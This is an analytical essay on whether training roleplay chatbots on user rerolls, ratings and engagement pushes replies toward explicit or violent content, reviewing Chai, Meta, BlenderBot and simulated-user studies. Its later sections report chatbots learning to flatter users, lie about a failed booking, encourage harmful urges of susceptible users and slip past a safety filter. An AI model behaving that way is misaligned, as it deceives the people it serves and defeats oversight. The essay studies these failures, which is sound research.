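If this were true of roleplay, a stricter filter would only shift the peak in engagement to milder replies. Zuckerberg drew much the same conclusion about Facebook, and wanted to show content to fewer people the closer it came to breaking the rules.

But the same pattern would appear if engagement simply rose with explicitness, even if people weren't drawn to the line itself. The most engaging content that a platform allows would then always be just inside the line, wherever the line is. To tell these explanations apart, a company would have to move the line and see whether people's reactions to the same suggestive reply changed. Even then, some seekers might keep the reply only because the filter had removed what they wanted.

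YouTube contradicted Zuckerberg in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a company blog post. It reported no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average, and said surveys showed such content satisfied only a very small portion of viewers. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months.

YouTube has an interest in this conclusion, as Facebook did in presenting itself as fixing a problem common to all social networks. Zuckerberg also wrote about engagement with each piece of content, while YouTube's 0.5% concerns total time on the site. A lurid video can get many clicks and still make people watch less afterwards. Most of YouTube's discussion of borderline content is about misinformation, such as flat-Earth videos, so it is a poor guide to sexual content.

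*Ranking by Engagement* (2023), an essay by a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, offers a way to reconcile the two. It separates low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from sensitive content, such as nudity, bad language and abuse. Both get a lot of engagement. Low-quality content tends to drive people away over time, so removing it helps the platform. Sensitive content often keeps people coming back, and platforms often lose users when they reduce it.

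The essay also describes a selection bias. If a platform already demotes a category, people see only the items engaging enough to overcome the demotion, so the category as a whole looks more engaging than it is. Chat logs from an app that uses a filter or best-of-N sampling could be biased in the same way.

The best experiment on this subject is about toxic posts, meaning rude or hostile ones. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension secretly hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. It hid about 7% of posts, comments and replies. That group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook than the average, and a combined index of engagement across the three sites fell by a small amount, 0.054 standard deviations. The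 group also spent 22% more time on other sites such as Reddit.

*Ranking by Engagement* criticised an earlier version of this experiment because the effects looked too large and dropouts might have explained them. In the 2025 version, 10.6% of participants dropped out after the hiding began, with no significant difference between the groups.

So hiding toxic posts seems to reduce engagement somewhat, which goes against YouTube's account and supports a weak form of Zuckerberg's. But the extension hid posts above a fixed toxicity score, and the experiment didn't test whether engagement rises as posts get closer to a prohibited line. It also provides little evidence about sex or fictional violence.

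### What a reroll or a rating leaves out

The third explanation is that what people do differs from what they want. A log of rerolls and ratings leaves out several things that would reveal this difference.

One is the reason for the choice. As with the stowaway's reroll, the log looks the same whether the user found the output too explicit or not explicit enough. To learn viewers' reasons, YouTube surveys them about videos they have watched and asks why when they give a very low or very high rating. It then trains a model to predict the answers of viewers who weren't surveyed. A roleplay app could do the same after a reroll, although people who came for a story may not want to answer survey questions.

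Another is regret. A user decides within seconds whether to keep a reply, and the log doesn't record whether she feels differently the next morning or after a month of such conversations. Williams and colleagues call this myopia and list it among the reasons user feedback is imperfect. Even an angry response can count as approval, because a user who types "stop" after a character makes an unwanted advance has still kept the reply and continued the conversation.

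Ratings also leave out everyone who doesn't rate. For example, half of an app's users might like explicit replies and half might dislike them. Users who like an explicit reply might give it a thumbs-up 3% of the time, while those who dislike one give it a thumbs-down only 0.5% of the time because most of them reroll instead. Then 86% of ratings for explicit replies would be positive, even though users are evenly split.

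People who leave the app distort the data even more, because they stop producing any. In the model with seekers and a threshold of 25%, explicit replies should become rarer if w starts at 20%. But if half of the other users leave and all the seekers stay, w rises to 33% and explicit replies start to become more common, even though no one's taste has changed. The company may even see its average satisfaction rise, because the dissatisfied people have gone.

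### A faulty signal or a common preference

None of this proves that the signal is wrong about explicit replies in particular. To see when it is, let u(y) be the probability that a user who got reply y would still be glad of it when asked later. The keep rate a(y) equals u(y) plus an error b(y), and the covariance that drives selection splits in two:

Cov(e, a) = Cov(e, u) + Cov(e, b)

Here e is explicitness, as before. The first term is preference and the second is the fault in the signal. Errors unrelated to explicitness, such as rerolls out of boredom, leave the second term at zero. The signal favours explicit replies only if people keep them more often than they are later glad of them, and this gap is wider than it is for mild replies.

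For example, suppose users keep 90% of explicit replies and 80% of mild ones, but the next day are glad to have received only 70% of the explicit replies and 80% of the mild ones. Over ten rounds, training on the replies they keep would raise the explicit share from 5% to about 15%, while training on the replies they are glad to have received would lower it to 1.4%.

There is evidence for both terms on social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a preregistered experiment on Twitter, compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a chronological timeline. The ranking amplified emotional tweets that were hostile to political opponents. Users didn't prefer the political tweets it picked, so engagement looks like a faulty signal of what they wanted. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced angry and partisan content,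 though it may have strengthened echo chambers.

According to *Ranking by Engagement*, platforms that asked users directly about sensitive content were often disappointed to find that people felt fairly positive about it. If that holds for roleplay, a rise in explicit replies could accurately reflect what most users want.

A second experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found signs of both. They showed posts to 4,120 people, some of whom saw more toxic ones, and recorded who clicked to read the comments. Toxic posts raised clicks by 18%. They also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task. People seemed to want more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. There was no such difference for a post with swearing, which people found more entertaining than a cleaner version. This fits Beauchamp's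 remark that swearing makes a chatbot funnier. These results also mean that a company can't tell from clicks alone whether people enjoyed what they clicked on.

Survey answers can also mislead. People may be embarrassed to admit that they liked a sexual scene, which would make an accurate signal look faulty. *Ranking by Engagement* says that platforms often try several wordings of a survey question and choose the one whose answers best match their own measures of sensitive content. A company looking for regret can probably get it by choosing the right wording. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop with 18 people from platforms and research institutions, lists the quantity and quality of such data as barriers to wide use.

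### How to tell the explanations apart

A company could check whether a minority is responsible by calculating keep rates separately for each user in its existing logs. If a minority is responsible, the pooled ratio is above 1, but the typical user's ratio is below 1. If most people prefer explicit replies, or the signal wrongly suggests that they do, the typical user's ratio is also above 1. These ratios should come from similar scenes, because seekers start more sexual conversations.

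To test the filter explanation, the company could first give each version of the model the same opening messages in new chats, with the filter off. If the model writes explicit replies as often as before but users see more of them, only the filter has changed. If the model has changed, the filter may still be the cause, because it affects the log used for training. To find out, the company could randomly assign adult users to a stricter or looser filter, then train one copy of the model on each group's data.

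The cleanest test of the other explanations is to start from one base model and train several copies that differ only in how they use feedback. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Main cause of the rise | Equal weight per user | Same filter, but blocked replies and the rerolls after them left out | Judgements collected a day later instead of rerolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seekers, pooled with everyone else | Rise stops or reverses | Rise continues | Rise continues if heavy users still count for more |
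| Filter, through mislabelled rerolls | Little change | Rise stops or shrinks | Rise stops or shrinks |
| Faulty signal | Rise continues | Rise continues | Rise stops or reverses |
| Common preference | Rise continues | Rise continues | Rise continues |

The causes can also work together. A stricter filter makes seekers reroll more, which raises w and could push a minority over the threshold. In that case, either equal weighting or a looser filter might stop the rise, and neither result would show that the other cause was absent. The company would have to test the changes both separately and together.

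A faulty signal and a common preference are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because they produce the same pattern of rerolls. Only the survey answers in the last column of the table distinguish them, and those depend on who is surveyed. If the company surveys only current users, it misses those who left because of the explicit replies. It would need to choose respondents before training starts and follow up with them whether or not they stay.

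## Live tests on apps that trained on user behaviour

In the live tests that Chai and Meta have published, each company gave some users a new version of its system and others the old one, then compared how much the two groups used the app. These tests are simpler than training several copies of one model that differ only in how they use feedback, which would be expensive. Both companies published engagement results, but neither published a measure of whether replies became more sexual or violent. The tests therefore provide only indirect evidence about escalation, mainly through what can be learned from them about the feedback signals.

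### Chai's test of continuation, rerolls and stars

In Chai's March 2023 study, Irvine and colleagues used a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. That is very small by current standards, and Chai Research says it began serving 235-billion-parameter models in December 2025. In most of the tests, a small reward model, usually built on GPT-2, scored four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score. The comparison group talked to the same chat model without the reward model.

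The chat model's training text matters because a reward model can only select from replies that the chat model writes. Irvine and colleagues describe this text as novels and literature, which they preferred because ordinary dialogue had made the replies bland. hakurei's *Lit-6B*, the public description of this version of GPT-J, lists 2 GB of light novels, erotica and annotated literature. Mozilla's privacy guide review of the Chai app warned that users would find both "SFW and NSFW" chatbots. So explicit replies were almost certainly among the candidates, at least in scenes where they fit.

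Irvine and colleagues trained the reward models on a pool of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. For each conversation, they recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user rerolled the reply, and how many stars it got, if any. They made a separate label from each signal. A reply is good under the continuation label if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it, under the reroll label if the user didn't reroll it, and under the star label if it got at least a set number of stars out of four.

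Each full conversation appears in this data once for every turn the chatbot took, so long conversations count for much more than short ones. On 25 October 2022, the app logged 531,044 conversations. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest 1.2% therefore contained at least twice as many messages as the shortest half. If the training data had a similar spread, its few very long conversations influenced the reward model more than the shortest half did. The minority explanation depends on this kind of imbalance, but the study doesn't show whether the long conversations were sexual.

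However, those long chats barely affected the measure of success. A few very long conversations made the average length unstable, so Irvine and colleagues calculated the average only from conversations of at most 100 messages.

In the main test, they assigned new users to four groups for 30 days. One group had no reward model, and the other three had reward models trained on different labels. The changes below are relative to the group without one:

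| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Reroll rate | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't reroll | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points. The changes are relative, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rate, so a 30.3% gain could mean that 13 out of 100 new users were still using the app after a month instead of 10.

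The continuation label produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. This fits the faulty-signal explanation, since what keeps people typing evidently differs somewhat from what brings them back. A cliffhanger keeps a conversation going, and so does a character who won't accept a refusal. The reroll label raised retention much more, so a reroll may be closer to a judgement of quality. But users who come back after a month aren't necessarily glad of what they read, and a month is too short to show regrets that take longer to develop.

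The reward model that predicted rerolls didn't reduce them any more than the one that predicted whether users would keep chatting. The most likely reason is that the same bad replies, such as garbled or repetitive ones, make people both reroll and leave. If so, much of what these reward models learned had little to do with how intense a reply was.

The star ratings support the same conclusion. Users gave four stars, the maximum, in 84.3% of ratings, three stars in 10.8%, two in 3.1% and one in 1.6%. A reward model trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one trained to predict at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. The model trained to predict four stars lengthened them by only 1.24%, with a margin of error of 2.47 points, so it may have had no effect. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding four-star ones. Training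 on pooled star ratings from Chai would therefore mostly have taught a model which replies to avoid, but it isn't known whether those included explicit ones.

### Stronger selection and Chai's next steps

Chai had good commercial reasons to select outputs more strongly. Irvine and colleagues found that training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length it produced, with no sign of levelling off at 24 million rows. Making the model ten times larger added only about 5 points. These results favour training on plentiful signals, such as rerolls and whether users continue the conversation, over ratings.

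Generating more candidates also lengthened conversations, by 6.9% with eight instead of four and by 13.6% with 16. Irvine and colleagues still used four, because more candidates cost more and slow the app down. When they delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. According to Chai's timeline, the company had enough computing power by December 2023 to generate eight candidates for everyone. Doubling the number of candidates shifts the replies users see further toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

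A reward model can also work with a chat model it wasn't built for. Irvine and colleagues tested theirs on Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Pygmalion alone produced conversations 16.4% longer than their own chat model did. Adding the reward model raised the gain to 54.3%, close to the sum of the two separate effects. A company that replaces its chat model but keeps the reward model may therefore continue to select for the same kinds of replies.

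People who worked for or with the company wrote the study, and the preprint still has placeholders such as "X%" where results should be. It tests only one step, choosing among a fixed model's replies, so it can't show whether the effects of users' choices build up over rounds.

The effects of selection could build up once Chai began to retrain the chat model itself with PPO and DPO. Chai Research claims that DPO raised engagement by 20% and that a switch to GRPO in March 2025 raised it by another 15%. It also reports that screen time and revenue both rose 25% after the upgrade to the 235-billion-parameter models. The company gives no margins of error and doesn't describe the tests. Compounding selection would produce repeated gains, but so would bigger models, and Chai changed both its training methods and its model size within the same few years.

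In November 2023, Chai also introduced "model blending", which uses language models trained on different targets in the same conversation. If one model writes more explicit replies than the others, those replies could become part of the history that the others continue. Chai Research's *Applied Research* credits better AI with the company's gains in engagement and monetization and doesn't mention content.

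### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta's tests are newer and larger. Nie and colleagues developed 15 versions of a chat model for AI Studio, starting from Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1. They built the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and April 2025. Each time, they gave the new version to one randomly chosen group of users and the current version to another, and compared the groups for seven days.

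They report two measures. Breadth is how often the average user was active during the week, and depth is the amount of use among those who were active at all. Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose half of an app's 100 users send 10 messages a week and half send 100. If an update drives away 25 of the light users, average use among the rest rises from 55 messages to 70, even though nobody sends more. Breadth would show the loss, because its average includes people who stopped coming.

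Seven of the eight released versions improved engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better text. In version 9, Meta let users ask characters for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7%. In version 10, characters began to send pictures unasked, which was the main source of that version's gain.

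Meta's training relied less on users' behaviour than Chai's did, because its main reward came from annotators' choices between pairs of replies. The annotators also marked false refusals, where the model declined a harmless request, and replies that repeated stock phrases.

It was hard to predict which replies these annotators would find engaging. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 72.5% of pairs from the September batch, but only 57.2% of pairs from the October one. On comparisons made during live conversations with a character, agreement on later batches was close to chance. The lower agreement on later batches may reflect changes in the replies, the conversations or the annotators' tastes. Whatever the cause, it casts doubt on calculations that assume the same gradient in every round.

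Sexual and violent replies also had little chance to spread through the training data. Meta removes unsafe chats before training. It also runs safety classifiers when a user creates a character and during live chats, where the system rejects messages and replies that break its rules. Users can't give a blocked reply a thumbs-up, but suggestive replies that comply with the rules can still spread.

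In Meta's tests, engagement rose through most of the versions even though filters blocked or removed content that broke the rules, so a company doesn't need openly explicit replies to make a roleplay app more engaging. Engagement might still have risen faster with such replies, or milder flirtation may have become more common.

Meta did track several other changes in the replies. On user traffic, false refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. On internal tests, preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%, and replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests will probably write more romance, because some of those requests are romantic. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions also dropped from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, so the model may play flirtatious characters more faithfully. Users could see both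 changes as escalation, even if rerolls didn't cause them.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

In a small study, Meta's predictions of whether users would continue or give a thumbs-up largely agreed with the annotators' reward model. Nie and colleagues still used these predictions only for rejection sampling. They judged the predictions unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning because the chat model would have learned to exploit any error in them, and they found several errors.

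Some problems with thumbs-up data come from when users give the rating. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on this data scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to reward flattery. Its predictions also depended too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation, regardless of the latest reply.

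In the error most relevant to roleplay, the ratio of positive to negative labels varied greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic roleplay and image requests. A model can then predict the label fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without evaluating the reply.

The bonus can favour one candidate reply over another, even though all the candidates belong to the same conversation, because a reply can change what kind of conversation it seems to be. Suppose users give positive labels to 90% of replies in romantic roleplay and 60% elsewhere. After a neutral reply in an ambiguous scene, the model gives romance a 20% probability, so it predicts a positive label with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 66%. After a flirtatious reply, it gives romance an 80% probability, and the prediction rises to 84%. The model therefore scores the flirtatious reply higher even if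 users in that scene like both replies equally.

The numbers are invented, and Nie and colleagues don't report which kind of conversation had the higher ratio. If romance had the lower ratio, the same error would push ambiguous scenes away from romance. A company can find out which ratio is higher by comparing them in its own logs. It could also avoid the problem by training only on pairs of replies to the same message, since the general level for that kind of conversation then cancels out.

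In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in a post that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a small live test before the release, users had seemed to like the new model.

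OpenAI made several changes at once and didn't publish the effect of the thumbs ratings alone. The episode is also about agreeableness rather than explicitness, though the two can overlap in roleplay. A character who agrees to everything will agree to sex or violence when a user suggests it. But the user has to suggest it first, so this would not explain why a character makes a sexual advance on someone who came for a murder mystery.

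### Scores that can't be compared between conversations

Meta picked prompts with low average scores and got a fourfold excess of roleplay and romantic prompts. This happened because a Bradley–Terry model is trained only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same message, r(A) − r(B). Adding 5 points to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, so training doesn't determine their overall level. The scores therefore rank replies within a conversation, but a 3 in one conversation can't be compared with a 7 in another. The arbitrary level happened to be lower in long conversations, so picking prompts with low averages selected too many of them.

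Meta's later rule avoids this error because it is based on how much the scores for one message vary, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change their variance. But the new rule could give ambiguous scenes extra training. If the reward model scores flirtatious replies much higher or much lower than chaste ones, the scores will vary most in scenes where the chat model writes some of each. Whether the extra training makes those scenes more or less romantic depends on which kind of reply scores higher.

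### When the reward model was wrong

Version 12 was Meta's clearest failure. Before releasing a new version, Nie and colleagues measured its win rate, or how often a reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's. Successful releases usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic, which looked like a big improvement, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

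They concluded that training had pushed the chat model toward replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, and that the reward model's scores were unreliable for such replies. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. They also compare the results on user and internal traffic, since a large gap suggests that the model has learned the quirks of one data set.

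A sharp rise in emoji use in versions 11 and 12 accompanied the failure and made replies seem formulaic. Emoji use fell after Meta changed its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data. But version 11 had been one of the most successful releases, so the increase began while engagement was still rising.

Explicitness could likewise increase past the point where users enjoy it if a reward model scored replies higher just for being explicit. A company that runs live tests would probably notice this when engagement fell. But those tests don't protect against gradual changes that keep people on the app longer, whether or not they are glad of it later.

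### Style copied from earlier turns

Nie and colleagues at Meta also found that a feature of replies can become more common even when it is hidden from the reward model. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

They attribute this to the conversation history. Language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns, and those in the training conversations contained emojis. They conclude that training can amplify what the model copies, and that developers need to clean both the training conversations and the reward model.

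The experiment doesn't quite prove that copying spread the emojis. The reward model's input still included exclamation marks, slang and general cheerfulness. If it scored cheerful replies higher, and those replies also tended to contain emojis, emojis would have spread even without copying. A better test would train two versions of the model with the same reward, one on the original conversations and one on conversations without emojis. If copying is the cause, the rise in emojis should largely disappear in the second version.

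Other results from Meta offer some support for copying. The company reduced overused phrases such as "OMG" by 60% in live chats by cleaning both the text the model imitated and the conversations used for reinforcement learning. Because it cleaned both at once, it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

If explicit language behaves like emojis, stopping the reward model from giving points for sex won't be enough to prevent a drift toward it. Suppose the stowaway has coaxed the captain into a sexual scene and the company later uses that chat for training. The captain's earlier replies are part of the prompt, and a model that continues in their style will be explicit too. Selection within one user's conversation would then make the model more explicit for everyone, even if the reward model didn't favour explicit replies. Unlike with emojis, though, the model needs to continue a sexual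 scene to be a competent partner in it, so harm arises only if the habit spreads to other scenes.

Companies also have an incentive to train each new version on recent chats, which the previous version helped to write and which contain the most recently copied habits. When Nie and colleagues used prompts from the latest version's traffic instead of older traffic, depth rose by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

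Meta's method limits what the model can learn from this because it takes the conversation so far as given and improves only the next reply. The model gets no direct credit for a suggestive remark that leads to an engaging love scene ten turns later, so the training encourages slow seduction less than rewarding whole conversations would.

### Why engagement can't stand in for explicitness

Chai's reroll rates are weak evidence about sexual content. If a reward model always picked an explicit reply when at least one of four candidates was explicit, the explicit share would rise from 5% to 19%. With the invented keep rates used earlier, 90% for explicit replies and 80% for mild ones, this would cut the reroll rate by only about 7%.

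Chai measured falls of about 8% to 9%. A reward model that only filtered out garbled replies could produce the same numbers and leave the explicit share unchanged, or even lower it. Given how weak GPT-J was and how little the four-star label helped, filtering out bad replies probably accounts for most of Chai's gains. But explicit replies could easily have risen by a sizeable amount without these figures showing it.

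Outsiders can test this more directly at Chai than at most companies. Irvine and colleagues released the anonymised conversations with their labels, and Chai has published reward models trained on them. A researcher could write pairs of explicit and mild replies to the same messages, matched for length and quality, and see which ones a reward model scores higher. Running this separately on romances, adventures and ambiguous scenes would show whether the scoring depended on context. The same could be done with violence.

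A researcher could classify each reply in the conversations as explicit or mild, then compare how often users rerolled each kind in similar scenes. Irvine and colleagues report no such comparison, although their data would support one.

The answer would apply to the replies that Chai's users saw, which weren't a full sample of what the model could write. Chai Research's description of *gpt2_xl_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model*, one of its published reward models, gives the settings used to generate those replies. They could be at most 64 tokens long, or roughly 50 words. For each word, the model chose only from the most likely options that together made up 72.5% of the probability. This makes surprising turns rarer, so the data may contain few cases where a character became explicit in an innocent scene, which are the cases that matter most to users who didn't want explicit content.

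It would also be hard to separate users who seek explicit replies from everyone else in this data, because the labels that Irvine and colleagues list describe the reply and the conversation but don't identify the user. If explicit replies had the higher keep rate, this could mean that most users preferred them, or that a few people with very long conversations did.

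## Laboratory experiments on training with user feedback

Chai and Meta reported how much people used their apps, but not how hostile or sexual the replies became. Laboratory researchers can count such replies directly. After training models on users' reactions, several groups counted controversial, inappropriate or harmful text, but they didn't measure sexual content separately. The clearest measurements of sexual content come from image generators.

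### Ranking BlenderBot's replies by users' reactions

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used logs from BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. The logs contain 3.1 million chatbot replies and about as many user messages. BlenderBot made ordinary conversation and wasn't a roleplay app.

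The researchers labelled each reply by what the user did next. Under the simplest label, a reply was good if the user answered it at all. Some stricter labels required an answer of at least 5 or 20 words. Others required an answer of at least 5 words that a separate classifier judged positive, joyful or not negative. For each label, the researchers trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation and the reply. They then used best-of-N selection, generating 20 candidate replies with a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot and picking the one the classifier scored highest.

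Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the ordinary model's reply. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then labelled the content of the replies, and its labels matched the researchers' labels more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| How the reply was chosen | Lead | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
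|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | – | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| Most probable candidate | +3 | 43% | 16% | 7% |
| User likely to answer | −1 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 20 words or more | +12 | 46% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Answer of 5 words or more | +5 | 56% | 19% | 9.5% |
| Same, and not negative | +8.5 | 60% | 13% | 6% |
| Same, and positive | +6.5 | 41% | 9.5% | 6% |
| Same, and joyful | +9.5 | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

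Choosing replies that users were likely to answer made the chatbot's replies more controversial and less friendly, and crowdworkers liked them no better than the ordinary replies. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer halved the share of controversial replies, and crowdworkers preferred the result. Of the leads in crowdworker preference, only those of 12 and 9.5 points were statistically significant at the 5% level.

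The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per method. With samples that small, a gap as large as that between 17% and 24.5% would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is much too large to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore only suggests that predicting an answer makes replies more controversial, but it is convincing evidence that the choice of signal matters.

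The effect was also far below the maximum. If 17% of the candidates were controversial, a classifier that always preferred controversial replies would have shown one 98% of the time. The actual classifier multiplied the odds of a controversial reply by about 1.6. If a company trained on the selected replies and each round multiplied the odds by 1.6, the controversial share would reach 67% after five rounds. Pang and colleagues didn't run a second round. They suggest that redeploying the model might instead correct an excess, at least of questions, because users would react badly to too many.

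### Why the signal changed the direction

Suppose the captain insults the stowaway and she types three furious lines in response. The insult was a good reply if any answer counts as success, and an even better one if long answers count, but a bad one if only joyful answers count. In the covariance formula, each case keeps the trait e but replaces a with a different signal, which can change the sign of the covariance. Pang and colleagues similarly suggest that provocative replies score well because provoked users write back.

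Another possible explanation is the error that Meta found in its own data, where a classifier's scores depend on the kind of conversation and not on the reply. If hostile users answered more often, a classifier could score replies highly just for sounding like part of a hostile conversation. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) gives message counts for an earlier slice of the BlenderBot logs, and these make the explanation unlikely. Users sent about 0.89 messages per chatbot reply in both hostile and other conversations, so identifying a hostile conversation would hardly have helped a classifier predict whether the user would answer.

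The replies chosen to elicit long answers had the largest lead among crowdworkers, but they were as unfriendly as the ones chosen to elicit any answer at all. Crowdworkers presumably liked something else about them, and the unfriendliness came with it, which is the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues described.

Training a roleplay model on users' joy would not necessarily prevent escalation. A user who enjoys a sexual reply may well write a joyful answer, so the same signal that made BlenderBot less hostile could make a roleplay model more explicit. Training on joy might also remove violence from horror stories even when users want it, because roleplay users write in character. A sentiment classifier would label "She screams and backs against the wall" as fear, even if the person typing it is enjoying the story.

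Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant partly on the heart reactions users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. Hearts rose by up to 28% in a live test and the assistant's tone became bubblier, but the heart reward tended to conflict with the safety reward. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped. In roleplay, the same bias would make a model more willing to write a sex scene when a user asks for one.

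Users also give feedback in words. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied this feedback in two public chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat, and described it as a noisy training signal. A new reply that takes the user's complaint into account can match what the user wanted better than a second attempt at answering the original message, but a reroll doesn't include a complaint.

### Retraining on simulated thumbs

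Williams and colleagues did run the loop for many rounds, but with simulated users. Each round had four steps:

1. The chatbot, a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, answered opening messages that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama, played the user and rated the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
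4. The researchers trained the chatbot on both groups with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs.

The experiments used four settings. In the therapy setting, users described an urge, such as to gamble, steal or hurt someone, and susceptible users rated encouragement highly. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users in the third setting were unsure whether to try something risky, and users in the fourth asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

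Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the urges, lie about having made the booking, leave out the risks and agree with extreme opinions. It had done almost none of this at the start, apart from giving some bad advice in the third setting. The results were similar with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training only on the best conversations, which resembles Meta's rejection sampling, also produced similar results, but learning was slower and less reliable.

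These harms are quite different from explicit or violent fiction. The therapy users who talked about violence described wanting to hurt real people, and none of the settings involved sexual roleplay. The experiments are still relevant to roleplay because, once some users rewarded replies that the original model almost never wrote, repeated training quickly led the model to write them.

### How the chatbot recognised susceptible users

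In the test where only 2% of therapy users were susceptible, the chatbot could read notes about each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or too dependent on it. Williams and colleagues then made half of the users susceptible and tried other cues. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the rest liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this cue and picked up the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes.

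In a harder version of the experiment, the model had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages were difficult to distinguish. The model had difficulty telling the groups apart after one message but not after two. A roleplay model might likewise learn to recognise users who want sexual content from their favourite genre or punctuation, even if they never ask for sex.

When both groups sent identical opening messages, the chatbot could only distinguish them by the rest of the conversation, and it often made mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. This is the best experimental evidence that feedback from one group can change the replies another group gets. The 20% figure probably depends on the even split between the groups, since Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the proportion of susceptible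 users.

Standard tests barely detected any of this. The retrained models' scores on two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic text often didn't change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference from the original model. A company that checks a roleplay model only with neutral prompts could miss escalation that happens mainly with seekers.

### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This improved scores on the standard tests but did little in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. In the simple calculations with one kind of conversation, mixing in that much unchanged data would have limited the drift. The safety examples probably had less effect here because they came from other kinds of conversation, so the model could learn from them without changing how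 it answered susceptible therapy users.

Their other safeguard was the second language model, which removed harmful conversations from the training data. They tried guiding it with a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they trained the chatbot against the conversations it had flagged. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best.

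In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying that it had made the booking. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter rarely flagged this as harmful, although its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the failed booking. On a roleplay app, a filter that removes explicit scenes from the training data could similarly leave in a long, suggestive build-up.

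### What simulated users can show

The researchers wrote the simulated users' tastes into the instructions, including the assumption that some users reward harmful replies. The simulation can therefore show how training on that reward changes the model, but not how many real users would give it or whether people on a roleplay app keep explicit replies more often than mild ones.

The feedback was also much more plentiful than on a real app. Williams and colleagues found that language models were bad at giving a thumbs up or down only occasionally, so the simulated users scored everything and the researchers kept the highest and lowest scores. A conversation had to be in the top sixteenth to count as good, whereas on Chai a reply only has to be good enough that the user doesn't reroll it. Selection was therefore probably far stronger per round in the simulation.

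The conversations had only one or two exchanges. Training on up to ten exchanges was so unstable that harmful behaviour hardly increased further, so the results are little evidence of what happens in a romance that builds over an evening. The simulated users' tastes also stayed the same between rounds, which is unlikely on a real app.

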